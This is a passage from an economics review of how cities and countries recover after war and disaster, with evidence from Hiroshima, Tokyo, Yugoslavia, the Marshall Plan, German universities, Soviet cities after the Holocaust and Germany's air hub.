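With increasing returns this strong, the model can have more than one equilibrium. Takeda and Yamagishi searched for another by guessing differently where people would live and work in 1975, working backwards to 1945, and revising the guess until the path began with the actual distribution of survivors and jobs after the bombing.

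In one version of the model, Hiroshima's centre never recovers. By 1950 it has even fewer residents than in the months after the bomb. The city grows instead around Niho-machi, a block near the port and home to Toyo Kogyo, the manufacturer now called Mazda. The bomb damage, the sites and the benefits of density are the same as in the version where the centre recovers. The two versions differ only in what people expect, and in both, those expectations turn out to be correct.

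A rough calculation shows how much the appeal of a site in the centre can depend on where employers expect others to go. If they expect the centre to have ten times the job density of a rival district, an α of 0.19 implies that it will be about 56 percent more productive than the rival. If they expect it to have only a tenth of the rival's density, the same α implies that it will be 36 percent less productive.

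So Hiroshima may have recovered as it did because people shared the expectation that it would. Nobody surveyed people there about this in 1945, and Takeda and Yamagishi do not claim to know why people came to expect a recovery. Many did not at first. A rumour spread that nothing would grow in the city for 75 years, although radiation fell quickly and a typhoon in September probably washed away much of the remaining contamination.

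The city government's recovery plan may have changed some minds, but it appeared after the recovery had begun and had little funding. The reconstruction budget for 1947 was about 2.5 percent of the estimated total cost. The government had built only 3,000 homes by 1950, although the bomb had destroyed or damaged more than 70,000 buildings.

Property rights survived, so some owners could return to their plots, but they were probably too few to restore the centre alone. Less than a tenth of people in Japanese cities owned land before the war, and most of those near the explosion had died. Takeda and Yamagishi simulated a recovery without the benefits of density, assuming that a fifth of the population had owned land and that every surviving owner came back out of attachment. The simulated centre still did not recover strongly.

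Memory of the prewar city may have been enough to bring the centre back. In the model, the centre also recovers if everyone expects the prewar pattern to return. The tram lines and the site of the castle would have reminded people where the centre was. Each resident only had to believe that the others remembered the same city and meant to go back to it.

In Yokohama, the US Army occupied the old centre for nearly ten years after the war, and the business district moved elsewhere. Takeda and Yamagishi cite this as evidence that city centres can shift. The move is also consistent with people returning only to places where they think others can return, but the occupation itself kept businesses out, regardless of what people expected.

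### Whether the model underrates the site

In a conference discussion of the draft, also titled *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, Hsu (2024) objects that the model does not explicitly include land or housing. People accept long commutes partly because they get larger homes for their money. Because the model omits this, it attributes long commutes to very good sites in the suburbs. It then underestimates the quality of the central site and has to attribute the concentration of people there to the benefits of density. Takeda and Yamagishi count the effect of housing prices as part of β, so they do not ignore it altogether, but Hsu's objection is a good reason to doubt that the centre would have failed without those benefits.

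Hsu also argues that some of the centre's advantages survived the bomb. It may have wrecked tracks and stations, but the land for the railway lines was still there and still publicly owned. If the lines still met in the same place, people had a practical reason to return, besides their memory of the centre. Takeda and Yamagishi control for distance to stations and for travel times, which partly answers this argument. However, expectations and transport are hard to separate, because a working tram makes a place more useful and also gives people reason to believe it has a future.

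Hsu's own example is Taipei, whose business centre moved from the river towards the main railway station in the colonial era. Since the 1990s, a second business centre has grown in a district that planners laid out for it. Hsu concludes that buildings and people can return after enormous shocks, while changes to transport and planning can move a city's centre permanently. Expectations could also play a part, since a new railway or official plan gives people a shared idea of where the city will grow.

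### Burned neighbourhoods in Tokyo

The Hiroshima records cover population and jobs but not living standards. *Destruction from Above*, a working paper by Harada, Ito and Smith (2019), compares Tokyo neighbourhoods decades after the firebombing. In the worst raid, on 10 March 1945, 325 bombers dropped 1,665 tons of incendiary bombs and killed about 84,000 people. The crews flew at night in strong winds, without radio contact, and could see almost nothing below them.

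Where the bombs fell depended partly on planning, because crews had orders to avoid the Imperial Palace and planners set aiming points before each raid. Harada and colleagues, who graded the damage from aerial photographs, therefore controlled for each neighbourhood's distance from the palace and the aiming points. They also found that differences in wealth and in how flammable the housing was did not explain the damage.

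The most heavily burned neighbourhoods had higher unemployment and more crime, apart from burglary. Their residents had less education, and fewer were professionals or executives. The published version, *Destruction from Above* (Harada, Ito and Smith, 2024), focuses on social ties. Smith reports that the most heavily damaged neighbourhoods were less likely to have a registered neighbourhood association and did slightly worse on social and economic measures. The differences are modest, and some vary from year to year.

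Unexploded bombs, which seem to be the reason in Laos, are unlikely to be the reason here, because the incendiary bombs contained little explosive. Harada and colleagues think the raids broke up communities. Families fled or died, relatives elsewhere took in orphans, and developers built on the cleared land. In an internet survey that included money-sharing games, residents of badly damaged neighbourhoods were less altruistic. They were also less likely to come from families that the bombing had affected, which suggests that many original families never came back.

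The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The share of today's residents who moved in from elsewhere does not account for the differences between neighbourhoods. This counts against an explanation based on displaced communities, but only weakly, because recent moves reveal little about who left in 1945. The photographs also cannot show whether a concrete building burned inside, so a burned-out business street might look intact. If such streets were already more prosperous, some of the gap between damaged and undamaged neighbourhoods would have existed before the raids.

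Rebuilding can also change who lives in a place. Smith notes that reconstruction in Tokyo was slow to begin, which gave inequalities time to become established. London rebuilt during rationing and shortages, under pressure to provide more public housing, and the new buildings were often of lower quality than the ones bombs had destroyed. Households that can afford to choose may avoid streets with these buildings. If people also care who their neighbours are, this avoidance can spread to undamaged houses nearby and continue after the shortages end.

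### Tokyo after the 1923 earthquake

Fires after the Great Kanto Earthquake of 1 September 1923 had already destroyed more than 40 percent of Tokyo, including most of its business district. About 3 percent of the population died or went missing. As in 1945, strong winds strongly influenced which areas burned. Ogasawara (2026) used this in *Urban Reconstruction and Population Redistribution* to compare burned and unburned areas before and after the disaster.

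By 1935 the burned area had about as many people as before the earthquake but fewer households, because officials had redrawn the plots of land as part of the reconstruction project, leaving less room for homes. Rents rose across the city, and most of all in the burned area. Builders put up taller dwellings there, so by 1930 total floor space was almost back to its old level, although it remained low compared with the rest of the city.

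People fitted into the burned area by sharing housing. Ogasawara calculates that about 70 percent of the adjustment came from more households per unit of floor space, mainly because single workers and couples rented rooms in other people's homes. The other 30 percent came from larger households, as servants and shop employees moved in with their employers. A clerk who had rented a small house before the earthquake might afterwards have rented a room or slept above the shop. That clerk's return counts as full recovery in the population figures, which don't measure housing conditions.

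The comparison with wartime Japan is limited because the earthquake struck a country at peace. Its government could carry out a large reconstruction plan within seven years, while Hiroshima's had almost no money. Yet the peacetime government did not restore the old pattern more exactly than Hiroshima's did. Its changes to the land kept the number of households down, whereas zoning rules drawn up before the earthquake had little effect on where people lived.

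### What a recovered total can conceal

Many businesses in rebuilt Hiroshima were new, too. On Hondori, a well-known shopping street, only 28 percent of the shops open in 1958 had been in the same place before the war, and the rest had started after the bombing. A count of shops or residents would show the street recovering, even though most of its prewar businesses were gone.

The Hiroshima model implies that a city's full recovery does not prove it had only one stable size. Davis and Weinstein took the recovery of Japan's worst-hit cities as evidence against a second stable size, but they tested for a threshold of loss beyond which a city would not recover. If people decide where to live based on what they expect to happen to the centre, there may be no such threshold. A centre that has lost almost everyone can still recover if they all expect it to, while a much smaller loss can lead to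 decline if they don't.

Takeda and Yamagishi think this may explain why war damage so often fades while the effects of other shocks persist. After a war, people tend to expect a return to the way things were, and that shared expectation helps bring it about. After other shocks, such as a new border or a change in transport, people may have no such shared expectation. This explanation goes well beyond what they tested with their model. The model describes where people settle within Hiroshima but takes the city's total population from the data, so it cannot explain why people chose Hiroshima over another city.

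## Whole countries after war

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing places within one country, so it leaves out any loss the whole country shares. A bombed region can catch up with its neighbours while every region stays poorer than it would have been without the war.

### Why regional and national results differ

A large part of the harm from a war spreads across the whole country, including places far from the fighting, because all districts share a currency, a central bank and foreign debt. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that by the fifth year of a major war, exports are almost a fifth lower and consumer prices more than a third higher than they would have been without the war.

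Local damage also spreads through trade. Korovkin, Makarin and Miyauchi used shipment records to follow Ukrainian firms before and after fighting broke out in the east in 2014. Firms that had bought from or sold to the conflict areas cut their output, and a model based on these links implies that the fighting lowered output in the rest of Ukraine by 5.5 percent. If output fell by 25 percent in the war zone and by 5.5 percent elsewhere, comparing the two would show a loss of only 21 percent in the war zone and none elsewhere.

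Comparing whole countries captures the shared loss, but there are fewer cases, and wars start more often in countries that are already in trouble.

### Organski and Kugler's phoenix factor

The best-known evidence that whole countries recover from war comes from *The Costs of Major Wars* (Organski and Kugler, 1977), a study of whether losing a major war weakens a country permanently. Organski and Kugler measured power by national output. For 32 cases from the two world wars, they compared each country's postwar output with an extension of its prewar trend. Winners and neutrals stayed fairly close to their trends. Losers fell well below theirs, but then grew faster and made up the loss within 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this the phoenix factor.

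The recovery time is close to the one Davis and Weinstein found for Japanese cities, but the claim is stronger because it concerns absolute recovery. The claim also depends heavily on the choice of prewar trend. Suppose a country produced 100 units in 1939 and 180 in 1964. A trend of 2 percent a year would have brought it to 164, so it has more than recovered, but a trend of 3 percent would have brought it to 209, which leaves it 14 percent short. Both trends may be defensible. For Germany, a trend that starts in 1932, at the bottom of the Depression, is much steeper than one that starts in 1928.

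Other economic changes in the postwar years also make recovery hard to measure. From 1933 to 1938, fifteen to twenty years after the First World War, the Depression had lowered output in several of the winning countries, so a loser could catch up with them without doing especially well. After 1945, nearly every industrial country grew faster than before the war, including neutral Sweden, so a defeated country could pass its prewar trend for reasons unrelated to recovery. Comparing losers with neutral countries helps, but few industrial countries were neutral.

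Most of the countries in the sample were also industrial states with schooled workforces and experienced administrations. A follow-up, *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), covered the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. All the countries that fought regained their lost population, but their economic results differed, with the most developed countries rebounding strongly. Population seems to be as poor a guide to the recovery of countries as it was in northern Laos.

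### Losses in wars since 1946

Balima and colleagues cover a much wider range of wars. Their data include 194 countries, with 170 conflicts that began and 158 that ended between 1946 and 2024. A conflict counts if it killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, and only for the country on whose territory it took place. They take countries where fighting broke out after at least five years of peace and compare their growth with that of countries that had no conflict in the surrounding years. This keeps countries that are still recovering from an earlier war out of the comparison group. In simplified form, they estimate

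ln y(t + h) − ln y(t − 1) = β_h × (war starts in year t) + controls

Here y is output, and β_h is the effect of the war h years after it began. The controls account for each country's usual growth rate, worldwide booms and slumps, and the country's recent growth.

| Event | Output in first year | Third year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | −2.8 percent | −5.6 | −6.7 |
| 1,000 or more battle deaths | −4.5 | −8.7 | −8.6 |
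| 25 to 999 battle deaths | −1.2 | −1.7 | −2.4 |
| Conflicts within a state | −2.4 | −5.8 | −6.9 |
| Conflicts between states | −4.2 | −4.2 | −5.2 |
| Banking crises | −1.5 | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| Severe natural disasters | −1.7 | −3.9 | −5.6 |

The later figures for small conflicts and natural disasters are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Balima and colleagues conclude that wars cause larger losses than natural disasters, but the estimate for disasters is too uncertain to confirm this. The difference between wars and banking crises is clearer.

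Balima and colleagues estimate an average loss of 11 percent by the tenth year, with a 95 percent range from about 5 to 17 percent. In *The Economic Consequences of War*, Benmelech and Monteiro studied 115 conflicts in 145 countries and found an average drop of 13 percent, with no recovery even after a decade. Balima and colleagues think their estimates are lower because they chose the comparison countries more strictly.

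More than half of the conflicts in the IMF data lasted over two years, so both figures average countries at peace with countries still fighting, and neither measures the lasting loss after a war ends. Wars that ended within two years are more informative. In those cases output was 6.8 percent lower in the third year and 6.7 percent lower in the fifth, so countries recovered almost none of the loss in the first years of peace.

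The IMF team probably made the losses look larger by choosing conflicts for their economic impact. To drop minor skirmishes, the team asked ChatGPT whether each conflict had a large impact on the economy, then reviewed the answers by hand. With all conflicts included, the fifth-year loss is 4.9 percent instead of 6.7 percent. Wars that began for economic reasons are less of a concern, since leaving them out hardly changes the result.

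### What recovers when the fighting stops

Balima and colleagues then follow 142 cases in which peace lasted at least five years. Compared with countries that had no war, output rose by 1.2 percent in the first year of peace and by 3.9 percent by the fifth. The five-year gain is a little over half of the 6.7 percent that countries typically lose in the first five years of a war, and about a third of what they lose in ten years.

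They call this recovery slow, but it is faster than the Solow model predicts. If 5.3 percent of the remaining gap closes each year, as in the earlier example, only 23 percent of the original gap closes in five years. The source of the growth doesn't fit the model, in which output recovers because people rebuild capital. Employment rose by 2.2 percent over the five years, while the capital stock grew no faster than in countries that had not been at war.

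The capital estimate is precise enough to count against the model. For lost capital alone to explain a 7 percent fall in output, about 20 percent of capital would have to be gone. Under the model, capital would then grow about 5 percent more than usual over the next five years. The estimate is −0.9 percent, and the top of its range is 1.5 percent. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Transition Report 2022-23* similarly finds that capital stocks are on average still 12 percent smaller five years after a war ends.

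The estimated rise in productivity is 1.2 percent, which would add almost as much to output as the extra workers do, but the range runs from −2.7 to 5.1 percent. The evidence against a recovery is therefore much firmer for capital than for productivity.

Balima and colleagues attribute the rise in employment to soldiers taking civilian jobs and refugees coming home. A country can gain from these shifts only once, so recovery in the first five years is a poor guide to the next ten, when further catching up would have to come from new capital or higher productivity.

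To see why capital stays low, they examined the accounts of about 5 million firms in 53 countries. For firms within 20 kilometres of fighting that had killed at least 25 people, they compared the five years afterwards with other times at the same firm. The average surviving firm had about 6 percent more workers and 5 percent less capital, though the capital figure is only weakly statistically significant. Firms with little net worth had 10 percent less capital and were 8 percent less productive. Firms with strong balance sheets had 10 percent more workers and were 5 percent more productive.

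This pattern suggests a shortage of credit, because banks won't lend to a firm whose collateral has burned. Fear of renewed fighting would also discourage investment. Another possible explanation is that war lowers efficiency (A in the Solow model) as well as destroying machines, so new machines earn less and owners have less reason to buy them. The firm data can't separate these explanations well, and they leave out firms that closed and many of the small and informal businesses that would find it hardest to borrow.

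Peace lasted after 142 of the wars' endings, but fighting resumed within five years after another 114. Balima put the share that failed at about 40 percent, according to The Star's *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds* (2026). In countries where fighting resumed, output was only 1.1 percent higher five years after the fighting first stopped, which is indistinguishable from no recovery.

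To some extent this must be true, because the five-year figure includes the damage from the new fighting. In the first year of peace the two groups grew equally fast. Growth may also make a return to war less likely, since young men with jobs have less reason to rejoin a militia. But an owner deciding whether to rebuild a factory doesn't know whether war will return, and a risk above 40 percent is a good reason to wait.

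### Former Yugoslavia

*Ethnic conflicts, civil war and economic growth* (Kešeljević, Nikolić and Spruk, 2025) studies the wars that broke up Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Using data from 1950 to 2015, it compares 78 regions of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, North Macedonia, Serbia and Slovenia with synthetic controls, which are weighted blends of regions outside the former Yugoslavia. For Herzegovina-Neretva, in southern Bosnia, one version of the blend is 70 percent Ağrı and 20 percent Adıyaman, two provinces in eastern Türkiye, with small shares of three Italian and Greek regions.

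On average, output per head fell 38 percent below the blends. In 89 percent of the regions the gap looked permanent, with no sign of closing by 2015, while nine regions had a temporary loss. Losses in capital cities were about half as large as elsewhere, which Kešeljević and colleagues attribute to foreign investment, reconstruction work and more stable institutions. Losses were also about 60 percent smaller in the richer northwest, close to Austria and Italy.

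The wars displaced about 4 million people, and regions that lost more of their population became poorer relative to their blends. Kešeljević and colleagues calculate that displacement accounts for about a third of the economic loss. Ethnic division accounts for around 40 percent of the differences between regions. They think this is because people in divided regions cooperated less after the war. These are correlations across a few dozen regions, and economic failure also causes people to leave.

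The most severe losses were in North Macedonia and Serbia, although the worst of the fighting was in Bosnia and Croatia. North Macedonia left Yugoslavia peacefully in 1991. If destruction had been the main cause of the losses, Bosnia should have lost the most. All these regions lost a shared currency, a legal system and a home market of more than 20 million people. Serbia also went through international sanctions and one of the worst hyperinflations on record. Much of the 38 percent therefore looks like the result of institutional loss rather than physical damage.

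Comparing Bosnian regions only with Macedonian ones might make the war seem to have done little economic harm, because the Macedonian regions also lost a great deal.

The wars probably didn't cause all of the 38 percent loss. The study dates the shock to 1987, when Yugoslavia already had a debt crisis and high inflation. Most of the foreign regions had always been market economies, so the blends don't include the slump that nearly every socialist country went through around 1990. Another problem could make the losses look too small. Kešeljević and colleagues describe the comparison countries as free of armed conflict, but Balima and colleagues date a conflict in Türkiye from 1984, and the Kurdish insurgency was fought in the country's east and southeast. If it held back Ağrı and Adıyaman, the blend understates what Herzegovina lost. The loss from the wars alone could be well below 38 percent,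 but the estimate would have to be far too high for these regions to count as recovered.

### Labour and capital in the wrong places

War can make a country less productive without destroying anything, by separating workers from the machines they used. Suppose a country has two identical factories, each with 100 workers and 100 machines producing 100 units. When the front line nears the eastern factory, 80 of its workers flee and find jobs at the western one. With the production function used earlier and α = 1/3, the eastern factory now makes 34 units and the western one 148. The country still has 200 workers and 200 machines, but it produces 182 units instead of 200. An economist who knew only the national totals would record a 9 percent fall in efficiency.

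In *The Allocative Cost of War*, Gorodnichenko, Talavera and Amann (2026) use detailed records of Ukrainian firms, collected during Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, to document a collapse in allocative productivity, the part of a country's efficiency that depends on whether labour and capital are in the firms that can use them best. They examine how much the intensity of the fighting, internal displacement and economic instability contributed. During a war, a productive firm may be unable to get a loan or hire a welder, while a less productive one survives because it is in a safe town.

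Their data come from a country still at war, so the data can't show how long such losses last. West Germany's quick rebound in efficiency after 1946 suggests that the losses can be temporary. Workers can return to the eastern factory once the front moves away. But if they have settled in the west or emigrated by then, or if no bank will lend to the factory, the fall in efficiency will persist. In national statistics, it will look much like the effect of a failed legal system.

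### The Marshall Plan

The Marshall Plan, which many people credit for western Europe's recovery, gave the region's countries about $13 billion in American aid between 1948 and 1951. This was less than 3 percent of their combined output in those years.

This aid was too small to have rebuilt a continent. Four years of aid at 3 percent of output add up to 12 percent of one year's output. If the capital stock was worth three years of output, investing every dollar would have increased it by 4 percent and raised output by a little over 1 percent, far less than West Germany gained in a typical year of the 1950s. The countries that received the most aid also didn't grow the fastest. Britain received more than twice as much as West Germany and grew much more slowly, though it also had less ground to make up.

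Dollars could still have mattered more than this sum suggests, because Europe needed them to import essential coal, cotton and food that it could not produce. The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen concluded in *The Marshall Plan* (1991) that the aid was not large enough to have sped up growth much by relieving shortages, financing investment or repairing infrastructure.

DeLong and Eichengreen argued that the Marshall Plan worked mainly through its effect on policy. To receive aid, governments had to agree to balance their budgets, stabilise their currencies and open up trade. They also had to set aside an equal sum in their own currency, which they could spend only with American consent. The aid also made these policies easier to accept. After the First World War, European workers, employers and taxpayers had fought over who should bear the costs, and governments had often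 printed money to avoid choosing. American aid gave governments a little more to share, so they could free prices or cut deficits without an immediate fall in living standards. DeLong and Eichengreen suggested that western Europe might otherwise have become like Argentina, which kept extensive controls after 1945 and grew slowly.

This argument is hard to test because nobody knows which policies Europe would have chosen without the aid. West Germany got its new currency from the occupying powers before much Marshall aid had arrived. Others stress American pressure for competition, and a study of Ukrainian business described in the Kyiv Independent's *New study warns Ukraine must break up old business order to thrive* attributes much of the plan's success to the breaking up of cartels. That fits poorly with Eichengreen and Ritschl's finding that West Germany's organised interests soon returned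 after the war. The case that the money alone was too small is stronger than the case for any particular policy.

Later aid programmes have been far larger relative to the economies that received them. Foreign aid to Afghanistan equalled roughly 40 percent of the country's output in 2020, but the war went on and the government fell the next year. In an IMF report from April 2026, Balima and colleagues use an economic model to argue that aid works best alongside reforms that rebuild institutions, and that reducing uncertainty and rebuilding capital reinforce each other. This is close to DeLong and Eichengreen's view of the Marshall Plan, but the model's results follow from its assumptions.

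### What set Germany and Japan apart

The IMF data begin in 1946, so they leave out the recoveries of Germany and Japan from the Second World War. Both appear in the data only as countries that had no war. The slow recoveries from later wars therefore don't contradict the fast ones after 1945.

Part of the contrast also comes from when researchers measured recovery. Balima and colleagues end their study after five years of peace. Japan was still poor in 1950, five years after its surrender, and a study that ended then would also have found an incomplete recovery.

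Even so, Germany and Japan had advantages that most countries recovering from war since then have lacked. Both had been industrial powers before the war, so they had engineers, managers and skilled workers who knew how to run the rebuilt factories. In both countries, tax offices, courts and local governments kept working or soon resumed under the occupation. Most later wars have been civil wars, often fought over who should control those institutions.

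The war also ended for good in 1945. No armed group in Germany or Japan went on fighting, foreign troops guarded both countries, and the United States wanted them as strong allies against the Soviet Union. It sent aid to both (Japan's came outside the Marshall Plan) and opened its market to their exports. An investor in Osaka or Stuttgart could reasonably expect to be in business ten years later, while an investor in Kinshasa or Kabul with the same savings might sensibly have put them in a foreign bank.

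Because these advantages came together, two countries are too few to show how much each one mattered. East Germany had lasting peace and many of the same skills, yet its cities did not regain their place, so those two advantages were not enough on their own.

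## Wars that destroyed skills, communities and institutions

Comparisons between countries can hardly separate the effects of losing people from the effects of losing capital, because most wars cause both losses. German universities offer a cleaner test because, between 1933 and 1945, some science departments lost scientists, some lost buildings and some lost both, all within one country.

### Scientists and laboratories in Germany

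In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law that let it dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university teachers. About one in seven of Germany's physicists, chemists and mathematicians lost their posts. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many departments elsewhere lost nobody. Allied bombing later damaged the universities just as unevenly. Bombers aimed at city centres, not laboratories, so the damage to a department depended largely on where its building stood.

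*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the Nazi dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of university buildings affected departments' scientific output up to 1980. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its buildings. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961 and, in some estimates, were slightly ahead by 1970, perhaps because their new laboratories were better than the old ones. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the dismissals.

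The gap in the first few years is not very surprising. In the Solow model with α = 1/3, losing 10 percent of workers lowers total output by about 7 percent, and losing 10 percent of capital lowers it by about 3.5 percent. Mathematicians also need little equipment, and the dismissed scientists included some of the best in the world, so 10 percent of a department's staff could produce much more than 10 percent of its output.

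The difference in how long the losses lasted is more striking, because a university can hire replacements. Waldinger attributes the lasting damage partly to hiring, since departments that had lost strong scientists then recruited weaker ones. This makes sense if good scientists are better at judging candidates and if candidates want to work near them. A department would then have increasing returns, much as a city does, and could stay at a lower level after losing enough of its best people.

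Some of the later decline might have happened anyway, because Göttingen was among the world's leading centres of mathematics in 1931 and few departments hold such a position for fifty years. Laboratories also had a better chance of recovery than academic staff, since governments paid to rebuild them after 1945 but universities invited few of the exiles back. A serious effort to bring the exiles home might have shortened the loss.

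The exiled scientists kept working, so other countries gained some of the knowledge Germany lost. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated in 2014 that the arrival of Jewish chemists from Germany raised patenting by American inventors in their fields by 31 percent. If a war had killed these scientists, the rest of the world would have lost their knowledge too.

Ukraine is now losing both scientists and research facilities. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Russia's invasion had reduced the number of papers by Ukrainian scientists by about 10 percent. It had damaged buildings or equipment at 22 percent of the top universities, and about 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. The German experience suggests that these departures could do more lasting harm than the damage to buildings. But Ukraine's government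 wants its scientists back, so more of them may return than returned to Germany.

### Children who missed school

Bombing can also prevent people from acquiring skills. *Children of War* (Akbulut-Yuksel, 2014) studies Germans who were of school age during the Second World War. It compares their schooling with that of older people from the same region, who had already finished school, and then compares this difference between heavily and lightly bombed regions. Suppose the younger group had 0.1 years less schooling than the older group in a heavily bombed region, and 0.3 years more in a lightly bombed one. The estimated effect of the heavier bombing would be a loss of 0.4 years.

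In an earlier version of the study, Akbulut-Yuksel estimated that wartime destruction reduced these children's schooling by 0.4 years on average, and by 1.2 years in the hardest-hit cities. As adults they were about a centimetre shorter and earned 6 percent less. Ruined schools and missing teachers seem to have been an important cause.

If lost schooling were the only cause of the lower earnings, each missing year would have reduced earnings by about 15 percent, which is more than most economists think a year of school adds. Poor health may explain the rest. Big cities suffered the most bombing and also had less food than the countryside after the war, so the estimates may include some effects of hunger. Migration could also bias the estimates, because the families best able to leave a ruined city may also have been the most likely to educate their children. Akbulut-Yuksel reports that the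 results hold after accounting for migration.

A child who lost schooling at age ten in 1943 would have worked until the late 1990s, long after builders had replaced the schools. The loss lasted for a working lifetime, but a city can recover by educating the next generation, provided that it still has enough teachers. In Laos, the gap in schooling closed for children born later.

### Russian cities after the Holocaust

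German forces and their collaborators murdered about a million Soviet Jews, most of them by the end of 1942. *Social Structure and Development* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson, 2011) examines how the destruction of these Jewish communities affected the later development of the places where they had lived.

Two-thirds of Jews in Russia had white-collar jobs in 1939, compared with about 15 percent of the rest of the population. In the occupied regions with the largest Jewish communities, Jews made up less than 1 percent of the population but 10 percent of white-collar workers in trade and in health care. Acemoglu and colleagues write that 68 percent of physicians there were Jewish, but that figure exaggerates the Jewish share of all doctors because it comes from a census category covering only people who were not on the staff of any institution, a tiny group in the Soviet Union.

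Acemoglu and colleagues compared 278 Russian cities, 76 of which Germany had occupied. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(population in 1989) = β × (occupied × Jewish share in 1939) + controls

Here "occupied" is 1 for an occupied city and 0 otherwise. The controls include the city's 1939 population, as well as separate terms for occupation and the Jewish share. The coefficient β therefore measures whether a larger prewar Jewish share predicts slower growth in occupied cities than in unoccupied ones.

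The table gives the difference in population, in percent, for each percentage point of a city's 1939 population that was Jewish.

| Year | All 278 cities | Only the 76 occupied cities |
|---|---|---|
| 1939, before the invasion | −1.8 | +1.3 |
| 1959 | −3.8 | −0.7 |
| 1970 | −5.0 | −1.7 |
| 1989 | −6.8 | −2.5 |

The figures for 1939 are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so they do not clearly show that these cities were already falling behind. The gap grew for at least thirty years after the war. Jews had made up an average of 2 percent of the population of occupied cities. The estimate for all cities implies that a typical occupied city was about 14 percent smaller in 1989 than it would otherwise have been.

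In the same study, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 48 Russian regions. Those where the Holocaust had reduced the middle class more had lower wages and income in 2002 and cast more votes in 1991 for preserving the Soviet Union. A reduction one standard deviation larger went with average wages 9 percent lower. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that losing so many professionals and traders lastingly shrank the middle class, from which the Soviet state recruited local officials. Soviet planners based each new plan on what a place already produced, so a city that had lost clinics and workshops could go on receiving less for decades.

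This explanation also fits the finding that a city's total population loss between 1939 and 1959 did not predict how it voted in 1999, but the size of its former Jewish community did. Who died may therefore have mattered more than how many people died. This could be one reason Japan's bombed cities recovered, since the bombing killed people regardless of occupation or education.

But an effect this large is hard to believe. The study estimates that the Holocaust reduced the Jewish population of the occupied regions by about 39 percent between 1939 and 1959. The fall was not larger partly because many Jews had escaped to the east. If the cities lost a similar share of their Jewish residents, the direct loss was less than 1 percent of their total population, yet the estimated effect is a population 14 percent smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues recognise the problem and say they cannot rule out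 some other cause.

Comparing occupied cities only with each other is safer, because all of them went through the occupation. This lowers the estimated loss to about 5 percent, an estimate that falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The regional results rest on only 11 occupied regions, which had other things in common because they lay in the west of the country. In the occupied regions with the largest Jewish communities, the white-collar share of the population grew from 16 percent in 1939 to 29 percent in 1989. The missing part of the middle class is an estimate of how much more that share would otherwise have grown.

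The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the destruction of these communities had effects beyond the deaths themselves, but it is a poor measure of how large those effects were. Central planning may also have made the effects last longer than they would have in a market economy.

### Tacit knowledge

Universities and clinics depend partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argues that even bomb design depends on it. Designers need judgement to decide how far to trust a calculation, and they learn this from older designers and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing bombs, the world would lose some of its ability to build them, even with the documents still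 in the archives. Britain took more than five years to build its first bomb after deciding to do so, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war.

The United States later had trouble remaking one of its own weapon materials. A plant in Tennessee made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads until 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

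Engineers built a new facility and followed the old process as far as they could reconstruct it, but the product did not behave like the original. According to a 2009 account from Los Alamos, they traced the problem to an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the old process had left in and modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes from them would have omitted it. The engineers succeeded in 2008, after the government had spent $69 million on the problem.

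This loss was small, and no war caused it. The engineers needed about eight years even though they had money, working laboratories and old samples to compare with their own. The case also shows that people can recover lost practical knowledge if they can test their attempts. Recovery would presumably be harder for a skill such as surgery, where failed attempts injure people.

### A border and an airport

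Germany's division allows a test of how cities respond to a new border rather than to physical destruction. Stephen Redding and Daniel Sturm's *The Costs of Remoteness* (2008) compares West German cities within 75 kilometres of the new border with those farther away. Both groups had the same government, laws and currency, but the border cities had lost many of their nearest customers and suppliers.

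From 1950 to 1988 the border cities grew 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly than the others, leaving them about a quarter smaller than if they had kept pace. Differences in wartime destruction did not explain the gap. Small cities slowed the most, which fits lost trade as the cause, because small cities trade a larger share of their goods with other places. The gap opened despite federal subsidies for the border zone.

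The border cut these cities off for more than forty years, so their decline is not evidence that cities recover slowly from a temporary shock. The planned economy that held back East Germany's bombed cities also lasted until reunification. It is more relevant whether the cities near the border recovered after it opened, but Redding and Sturm's data end in 2002, which is too early to tell. The data show at most a modest recovery by then.

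The loss of Berlin's air hub is better evidence that an effect can outlast its cause. Before the war, Tempelhof was Germany's main air hub. While Germany was divided, only airlines of the Western Allies could serve West Berlin from the west. Lufthansa could not fly there and developed its main hub in Frankfurt. The restrictions ended in 1990 and Berlin became the capital again, but the hub did not move back. In 2002, Frankfurt handled roughly a third of passengers at German airports and Berlin less than a tenth.

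In *History and Industry Location* (2011), Redding, Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf argue that Germany's air hub could be stable in more than one city. Passengers change planes in Frankfurt because many flights leave from there, and airlines schedule flights there because many passengers change planes. They estimate that local demand for flights differs too little between Frankfurt and Berlin to explain why the hub is in Frankfurt. Moving it would also mean paying for new runways and terminals while the old ones still worked.

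The shift of Germany's air hub from Berlin to Frankfurt is the kind of permanent change that Davis and Weinstein looked for in Japanese industry and did not find. A hub is an extreme case, though, because its value comes almost entirely from its connections. The division of Germany also lasted long enough for Frankfurt to build a complete network, while Japanese firms could return to their old cities within a few years. Berlin's loss may have done Germany as a whole very little harm, since travellers could change planes in Frankfurt just as well.

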